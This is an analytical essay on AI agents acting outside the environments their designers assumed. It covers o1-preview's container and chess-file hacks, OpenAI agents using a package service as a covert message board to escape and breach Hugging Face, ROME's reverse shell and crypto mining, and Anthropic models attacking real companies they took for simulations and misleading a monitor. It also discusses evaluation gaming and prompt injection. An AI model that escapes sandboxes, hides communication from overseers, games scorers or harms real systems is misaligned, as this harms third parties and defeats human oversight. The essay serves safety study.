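In 2024, OpenAI tested its model o1-preview on security challenges in which an agent has to break into a program to obtain a hidden string. According to The Decoder, a configuration mistake gave the model access to an interface for managing the programs in the test system. Instead of breaking into the target, the model used this interface to start a modified copy that revealed the string. The designers had not listed the management software as something the agent could control. A leaked file only gives an agent information, but such a host service lets it operate other software. A safety argument that relies on a container therefore also has to cover the programs that run the container.

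Early in 2025, Palisade Research asked seven AI models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them. The models entered their moves through a command line. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some used Stockfish itself to find their next moves, and some overwrote the game's scripts. In one game, according to TIME, o1-preview was losing and edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces, forcing its opponent to resign. Editing that file is the missing action from the chess example at the start.

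Between 10 January and 13 February, Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each model. Without any hint, o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models never tried without a hint. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, began to try only after an explicit hint that normal play would not succeed. The newer o1 and o3-mini did not hack the game at all.

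The rates are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director, told TIME that developers change their models without notice, so repeating the tests could give different results. In preliminary trials, o1-preview hacked the game more often, but Palisade left those trials out of the final study because the rate later dropped, possibly after OpenAI tightened the model's safeguards. R1 may have done worse because heavy demand made the service unstable and gave the model less time to think.

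### When a shortcut is sensible

In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, who objected to how people described the chess results. Bergstrom calls it wild anthropomorphism to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it solves the task with the moves available, including rewriting the board. López adds that the result would reveal an alignment problem if the researchers had told the models to follow the rules and the models had still broken them.

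This is a good objection where the instructions don't cover the case. The models' task was to win, and o1-preview wrote during one game that this was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". The same reasoning applies to code. Somebody who reports a bug usually just wants it fixed. If another branch of the project already contains a tested fix, a competent programmer copies it, and a new solution would probably be worse. A designer may instead want to find out whether the model can devise the fix itself, and the prompt may not mention this.

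Instructions can also change whether the same act is acceptable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five versions of a prompt. The first tells the model to exploit every flaw it finds, to help the researchers improve their environments. The second says its only goal is to pass the grading script. The third is neutral, the fourth forbids exploits, and the fifth also forbids them and adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. Tricking the scorer therefore follows the instructions in the first prompt but violates those in the fourth.

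Instructions that failed to mention the behaviour cannot explain all the cases, however. UK AISI gave models security tasks with clear rules and a defined route to the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to get around the rules, and that their methods included explicitly prohibited actions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment made exploits much less common but did not eliminate them. López's condition for an alignment problem is therefore sometimes met.

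Bergstrom's objection is also about blame, which does not settle whether an exit occurred. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating without referring to motives. A model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task is implemented, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. Motives are also irrelevant to whether a domain-based safety argument holds. If its author assumed that the agent could not write to the board file, and the agent could, the argument's second premise was false, however reasonable it was to use the file. A reasonable exit may even be harder to prevent, because a model with good intentions could make it too.

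### Telling a shortcut from an exit

A shortcut is permitted if the designer would accept it as part of the job. Where the prompt doesn't say what that includes, CAISI asks what would be available in the real situation that the test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can't look up a later fix, so reading one isn't legitimate. Connecting to the internet to install a package is legitimate, but OpenAI's o3 used the same connection to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. Gui also considers the purpose of a command. Listing the whole Git history is routine, but requesting only the commits after the base commit suggests that the agent is looking for the answer.

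These tests leave some cases unclear. In one of CAISI's records, Claude Opus 4 searched a project's history for a string related to the tests for its bug and found a commit that changed the logic of those tests. The command was ordinary, but the commit was made after the version of the code the model was given to fix. CAISI found no case in which this model had read the official fix for its own task.

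Misconduct can also occur without an exit from the domain. OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program that halted whenever an internal check failed, and it disabled the check instead. The solution was useless but earned credit, so this was a reward hack. It was not an exit, because the agent's assigned task was to edit the source code. Zhang and colleagues describe an office task in which the user wanted only an evaluation of some suppliers, without placing orders or contacting them. An early version of their model read an archiving rule and submitted a procurement report to the finance system. A later version saved the report as a local file. The designers had supplied the finance tool and checked whether the agent used it, so the early version exceeded its instructions but stayed within the domain.

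In the chess study, whether the model left its domain depends on whose assumptions define that domain. The task presented the domain as chess, and rewriting the board lies outside chess. But Palisade's researchers were looking for this behaviour, so it was within the domain as they understood it. An experiment that leaves a gap open on purpose can show whether a model will use it, but not how many gaps designers overlook.

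Finding overlooked gaps requires reading what the agents did. CAISI had too many records for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers. Each reviewer receives a list of known tricks for the benchmark, examples of what does and does not count, a category for anything new and a flag for unintended solutions, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People checked every successful case before CAISI reported it, though the model reviewers may have missed others. Attempts were much more common than successes. On SWE-bench, for instance, several models edited the tests. This gained them nothing because the scoring system restores the original files before grading, so a designer who looked only at the scores would not learn about those attempts.

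## Sandboxes that allow one outside service

Gui could keep the container offline because the agents only had to read code and propose a fix. Running code offline is usually harder, because most programs rely on *packages*, which are software that other people have written and published on the internet. An agent that cannot install them often cannot run the program it has to repair, so a designer who wants a useful sandbox has to let some packages in.

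A package service supplies software to a sandbox without connecting the sandbox directly to the internet. The agent requests a package by name, and the service downloads it from a public collection, keeps a copy for later requests and passes it on. The network rules let the agent contact only this service, but the service needs internet access.

Let $R(x)$ be the set of systems that the network rules allow a program $x$ to contact. For an agent $a$ and a package service $s$, the designer's list is $R(a)=\{s\}$. But if a flaw makes the service carry out requests other than "send me this package", the agent can act on whatever the service can contact. In general, it can reach

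$$R(a)\,\cup\bigcup_{s\in F}R(s),$$

where $F$ is the set of flawed services within its reach. Each system it reaches this way may have flaws of its own and so join $F$. One flawed service with internet access therefore makes the domain far larger than the designer's list, even while every network rule for the sandbox stays in force.

### A test that depended on its sandbox

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes through a package service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Packages came from an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI chose this arrangement to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable.

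The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a given flaw in a program to break into it and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. That was acceptable only if the agents could not reach any real target. The test therefore depended on a domain-based safety argument. If the argument's second premise failed, the models' usual safeguards would not be there to limit the damage.

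### Notes left in the package service

Artifactory stored files that agents wrote to it, although OpenAI's staff had assumed that it only delivered packages. An agent first wrote a file to it on 20 April. On 8 May, during training, another agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents, which failed but left a file behind.

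Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have it, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. The agents could post with only the shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so the message board did not depend on any flaw in the software.

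The board disproved a second assumption, that agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate. Each container kept its agent's files from the other agents, but all the containers used the same Artifactory. Artifactory does not isolate users' activity from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), so agents could see which packages others were installing even before anyone left a message. In July, agents wrote messages as folder names, a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

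### Warnings that did not stop the tests

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. At about the same time, a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent's use of the board and some forbidden internet access, but the tests continued.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

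Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. Responders then discovered the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline. They brought up a fresh copy on 6 July, without the shared login and with the known flaw blocked, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered, although other staff had identified the board more than a week earlier.

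The response treated the break-in as a fault in one piece of software. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the incident's main model, an internal research model, while the first board was in use. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, an agent again reached a public web page. Later that day, agents running the research model started a new board.

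### From the package service to Hugging Face

Another assumption was that the network rules would hold whatever happened to Artifactory. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) around its container and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory, which had outside access. The rules depended on Artifactory to block this indirect route.

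With internet access, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on public pages. From 11 July, they used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used an account at another storage provider and a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

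Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in Artifactory led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, which by then had also broken into parts of its research infrastructure. On 20 July, the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found and saw that they matched. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

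### What the agents did together

The independent investigators include Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They count about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran the research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its hacking safeguards turned off.

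The board began when an agent asked for help after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues describe conventions that developed over the following days. Agents set up personal mailboxes, declared certain resources on hold and gave one another the chance to veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others.

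Communication also let agents do things that no single agent could. The scorer runs only after an agent has submitted its work and stopped, so an agent on its own can never observe it. With a board, one agent can submit and arrange for the others to learn what happens next. Several agents that had nearly used up their budgets did this, at the risk of failing their own tasks. A designer who checked each sandbox separately could have correctly concluded that no agent could watch the scorer alone, without noticing that a group could.

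Sharing also makes rare discoveries more dangerous. Suppose each of $n$ agents independently has a probability $p$ of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $n = 20{,}000$, this is about 86%. On average, only two isolated agents would find the flaw and be able to use it, but on a shared board all the agents can use it once one of them posts it. On 11 July, a single agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and a second agent reproduced it and posted the method. Of the 533 agents active on the board around that time, over 90% joined the attack.

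Wijk and colleagues checked some agents' reasoning and found that most recognised the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out. One agent had gained the ability to send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the board for consent, but dropped the plan after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). In about 1,300 records of agents' runs, Wijk and colleagues found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

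### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI explains the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions to the tasks online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. But their instructions required them to use the specified flaw, and after reading the benchmark's paper they believed the scorer would check that they had. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags alone.

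To examine motives more closely, the investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other agents' runs in private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
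| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the models had to pick one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators warn that these two reasons were often hard to separate. For example, a record of an earlier run might contain a solution and also reveal how the scorer had judged it. The investigators also did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The two accounts also differ in the periods they cover, since OpenAI's includes the weeks in May when agents were searching for missing files, which Wijk and colleagues did not study.

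The independent account is more convincing for July because it explains why agents that already had the flags kept going. If it is right, removing every copy of the answers, as Gui did, would not have removed these agents' reason to look outside the sandbox.

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data came from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the quality of OpenAI's response. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that they noted any removal important to their conclusions.

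They estimate that their records cover slightly over 90% of the relevant activity, based on trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in those records. Many records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they sometimes caught only much later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied but could not rule this out. The dates and message counts are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

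### ROME

A less well-documented case comes from a team connected with Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team built ROME, an agent for programming and other multi-step tasks. The team trained ROME in sandboxes run by a system called ROCK, which gives each task its own sandbox and limits each sandbox's network access separately.

The firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using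 tools and running code.

In the most serious episode, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, through which the outside machine could send commands back in. Rules against incoming connections do not stop this, because the connection starts from the inside. The team also found that graphics processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for either activity, and the tasks did not require them. The sandbox's limit on outbound traffic failed. The training system's measurements did not reveal the problem, and the team learned of it only because the cloud service ran a separate firewall.

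*Let It Flow* explains the behaviour only as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" under reinforcement learning. Its account of the incident doesn't name the tasks, give the number of episodes or quote the agent's reasoning. It is also unclear which model was involved, because the account appears in a section on preparing training data, and other models, including versions of Qwen and Claude, generated some of the data used to train ROME. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to get a high score, but *Let It Flow* reports no reward for it. Neither the team nor Alibaba had responded to Axios' questions when its article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* appeared in March 2026.

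In *sfv's shortform*, sfv wondered whether the agent had been trying to copy itself out of Alibaba's servers. A reply suggested the more ordinary explanation that the agent might have installed a malicious package. The connection would be nearly useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an outsider looking for computers to mine on. The team's comparison of timestamps can't settle this, because it indicates that the agent's actions set off the traffic but not who wrote the code that produced it. Installing a malicious package would leave a similar trace.

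If the reply is right, ROME is weak evidence that training makes agents seek resources. It would still be an exit, and would show another danger of letting packages into a sandbox. Packages are programs written by strangers, and once installed they can do whatever the sandbox permits, even if the service that delivered them works perfectly.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research environment and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. In the longer term, it plans to require risky code to run inside virtual machines, with separate layers of network control at the sandbox and at the wider group of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still contact, and is developing tools that use its own models to test these barriers regularly.

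How much a second layer helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. But a flaw in a service that both layers trust defeats both at once, so the second layer adds almost no protection against it. Under the new plan, high-risk runs must have no direct or indirect internet access, except to a service that supplies cached copies of online material. Other research runs may use that service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves each case. Both layers therefore still have to allow traffic to an outside service.

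OpenAI has also extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they cannot confirm that it is a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the run. In June, the opposite presumption let the tests continue. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

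Other measures change the models' behaviour instead of the sandbox. OpenAI is adding training rewards that discourage unsafe actions. In its preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, the software and standing instructions from its coding product reduced the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task to less than 1% of the previous level. If the same factor applied to the earlier example of 20,000 agents sharing a board, the chance that any of them finds the flaw would fall from 86% to about 2%. Over fifty such tests, the chance would be about 63%.

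## Real systems mistaken for a simulation

The agents in OpenAI's tests had to find a flaw before they could reach the internet. When Anthropic checked its own hacking tests in response, it found that some of its models had got online through a connection that had been open all along. The tests came from Irregular, a company that examines AI models for security risks before release. As in ExploitGym, a model had to break into a machine and retrieve a flag, in this case from a fictional company on a simulated network. Anthropic told the models in the prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines had access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

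Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gone online. In six of them, a model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. Four of these runs hit the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents. The two victims Anthropic had contacted by publication had not noticed anything. Like OpenAI's agents, the models ran without the classifiers that block hacking in released products.

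According to a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Anthropic says the models did not "escape". These were still exits, because the models acted outside the domain their designers assumed. The second premise of a domain-based safety argument was false before any model acted.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the model was able to reach a real company in the first incident. The scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented a company name but missed a little-known website that already used it. They also gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs it stayed within them. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate,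 someone who checked the environment by watching 1,000 complete runs would have had at least a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. OpenAI's models also hacked a real target because of Irregular's mistake, according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*.

### What each model made of the evidence

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the user's name, then searched more widely and found the real company. In its reasoning, it described a real website with 433 real users, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional company's and the exercise network could reach the site. It downloaded user data, deleted an account and continued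 until the server stopped responding. The model recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early on, it noted that the site's protection against automated sign-ups seemed like the real internet, and that on the real internet its plan would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of this concern because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that had issued the security certificates, and because it took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the scene. It did not reconsider when it needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and so looked for a phone number, and then for money to pay for one.

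The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely install new packages to check them. Mythos 5 mistook their scanners for scripted characters in the exercise. One scanner leaked its login credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. The model was preparing another package when the session ran out of time.

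The third model, which Anthropic built for internal research, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) investigating whether the internet was real. Some signs did point to a simulation, such as a reply that came back faster than the model thought possible over a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet and that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It broke into one company's application, then recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

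### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they were offline and asked them to attack something, so their conclusion that the targets were simulated was "arguably" reasonable. Designers of such exercises often add realistic details, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. Anthropic still wrote that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal whatever the model believed, and that the research model should have stopped sooner.

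The newest of the three models was the only one to stop by itself. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against concluding much from it, because these were three isolated incidents with different tasks and no controls.

The warning was justified. For an assessment published in September, Anthropic restarted the runs at chosen points, sometimes editing what the model had just read, and recorded what it did next. When researchers replayed the moment when the research model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120. But if the same reasoning carries over from one set of ten actions to the next, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

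The other replays suggest that the models responded much more to explicit statements than to evidence:

| Model | What failed to stop it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years (it acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record) | A note from the operator prohibiting access |
| Mythos 5 | Certificates and other signs of a real system (it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without them) | A line stating that the server was live on the public internet, which ended uploads by the original route |
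| Research model | The real company's name, as in the original run (it continued in 94.5% of replays) | A statement that the situation was real, inserted at the start of its reasoning |

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, extra signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which it mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but its actions stayed much the same. Even with the explicit line, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

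Anthropic now thinks the July report was wrong to infer what the models believed from what they wrote. It attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. In one experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the original model's observations one at a time and took 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies lacked the earlier context, including Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance made it reasonable for the original model to need more evidence.

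A second experiment avoids this problem. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. Hundreds of actions later, after much more contact with the real internet, the rate had fallen almost to zero. The prompt was the same throughout, so a model reading the evidence fairly should have acknowledged the possibility more often as the run went on.

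The September assessment adds a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August among runs its first review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's software blocked the command, and the model tried to quit seven more times without success. It then broke into a stranger's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Until METR reports, the detailed evidence about these models comes from Anthropic, which trained them.

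### How a false belief removes caution

Suppose a system weighs the benefit $B$ that an action brings to its task against the harm $H$ that the action would do if its targets were real. If the system assigns a probability $p$ to their being real, it goes ahead when

$$B > pH.$$

A system that is certain its domain is closed has $p = 0$. It will then take any action that helps with the task, however large $H$ is, so caring more about harm doesn't change what it does. The system now shares its designers' false assumption, which it got from the prompt in Irregular's tests.

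Near-certainty that a target is simulated isn't enough to justify going ahead. If the harm would be a thousand times the benefit, the system should hold back whenever the probability $p$ that the target is real is above 0.1%. In one replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 for this probability, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. It also argued that its next step, opening an account, was not the harmful one. That was a fair point about the account, but either figure would be too high to justify publishing the package.

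Evidence ought to raise $p$. By Bayes' rule, an observation $E$ changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid \text{real})}{P(E\mid \text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}.$$

If the system assumes the simulation is a perfect copy, every observation is equally likely under both hypotheses. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and no observation can change the system's estimate of whether it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 came close to this when it found several real websites and concluded that the simulated internet was very elaborate. The mistake is treating a perfect copy as likely in the first place, since hardly anybody would copy the internet for a hacking exercise.

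Training may encourage models to mistake real systems for simulations. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation during training is usually right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake, which it was. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

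A model's mistaken belief that a real system is simulated can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, a language model that reviews records afterward, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning. When the reasoning was included, its repeated assertions that everything was simulated misled the monitor, which flagged only about 1%.

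### A real network with supposedly fictional people

This kind of error can happen without a false prompt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access in hacking tests it ran in late July. In the worst run, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model had reasoned that GitHub, the website hosting the code, was "genuinely real", but it still took the people there for characters in the test.

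Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run without any real connection. Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its earlier progress, to which the researchers added facts indicating that the programmer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. After 16, it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 replays in 25. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that real people would be harmed.

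These results suggest that the false belief was not the only cause of the behaviour, since correcting it was not enough to stop the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than in response to direct questions, though they could not test this without details of the training. They also found that many of the model's reasons for calling the programmer simulated were invalid. For example, it inferred that an AI was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file.

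### Suspicion of being tested

Some newer models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests the institute ran on models before their release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

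The figure shows that the question almost always came up in that test, but not how often the model decided that the answer was yes, or whether its behaviour changed. Because the model really was in a test, the figure is at most an estimate of how often it suspects a test when there is one, and doesn't measure false alarms. Mistakes like those in July depend on how often a model treats its actions as harmless when the systems are real, and that rate could have almost any value even if the model usually suspects a test when there is one.

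Anthropic uses a narrower measure, in which a language model reviews evidence from inside the network and judges whether Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test and let this affect a significant choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the effect made the behaviour better or worse.

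A model's belief that it is in a test or simulation can make its behaviour better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating in one environment fell from 34% to 7% when a line added to the prompt said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise found that models that suspected their alignment was being tested generally did not attack. But in Anthropic's simulated version of the July tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and in every one of those runs it had described the systems or the people as fake.

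The effect plausibly depends on what the model thinks the test is for. If it suspects that somebody is checking its conduct, it has a reason to behave well, but if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise with invented victims, it may see no reason to hold back. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* offers some support for this. Models that reasoned a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Their experiments suggest that what a model thinks a test measures helps explain the gap.

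This makes simulated tests hard to interpret. If a model does harm in one and gives the explanation that nothing there is real, the explanation is true, and a well-behaved model might have acted the same way. But Mythos 5 gave the same explanation while it was breaking into a real company's database. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

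## Tools and credentials given to deployed agents

Irregular's tests reached real companies by mistake, but deployed agents work on real databases, mailboxes and servers because their users want real results. A user has to allow some actions on these systems and rule out others, usually by choosing which tools and *credentials* to give the agent. Credentials are the passwords and keys that a service uses to check that a request comes from someone with permission.

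A language model without tools only outputs text and, like Karnofsky's tool, changes nothing until somebody reads that text and acts on it. Once a developer connects the model to a command line, another program passes some of the text to the operating system, which runs it as commands. This single tool expands the model's action space to everything the user's account can do, including running other programs, installing software, reading and deleting the user's files, and contacting other machines.

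### How tools combine

An agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 ($10^5$) sequences, ignoring what it writes in each call. With 20 tools and ten calls, there are about ten trillion. Nobody can test them all, so reviewers may be inclined to check the tools one at a time, which doesn't test how they work in sequence.

A review that considers each tool alone can miss harms that need two tools. A tool for reading files discloses nothing by itself, because the contents go only to the agent, and a tool for sending web requests cannot disclose a file that the agent has never seen. But an agent with both can read a customer list and paste it into a request to an outside website. What the web request tool can disclose depends on what the agent has already read, which a review of that tool alone leaves out.

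The designer can avoid testing every sequence of tool calls by labelling each tool according to whether it reads private data and whether it sends data out. For ten tools, that takes 20 judgements instead of 100,000 tests. A program can then block any outgoing call that comes after a private read. This rule is safe, but it would stop an email assistant from doing its job, which requires reading private messages and sending replies. The designer might restrict that agent's recipients instead, but it could still send the wrong person's data to a permitted address.

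Outsiders can also exploit combinations through *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. The news site Auton AI News calls it the most exploited weakness in the year's security disclosures about Claude. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that attackers used it to steal working keys and credentials for code repositories.

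### Described, accepted and permitted actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a web address to a company's site and gives it a key for the hosting service. Three sets of actions matter:

- $D$, the actions the user describes or has in mind, such as adding and removing addresses.
- $U$, the actions the agent's tools accept. A command that sends web requests accepts any request at all.
- $P_k$, the actions that the service permits to anyone holding credential $k$.

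If $K$ is the set of all credentials the agent can find, including the user account it runs under, then the agent can perform

$$U\,\cap\bigcup_{k\in K}P_k.$$

Every action in this set but outside $D$ is missing from the designer's model. The agents that got out through OpenAI's package service needed a software flaw, but an agent can take these actions even when every component works as its makers intended. The set also depends on $K$, which the user may not know. A forgotten key in an old file enlarges the set as much as one the user provides on purpose.

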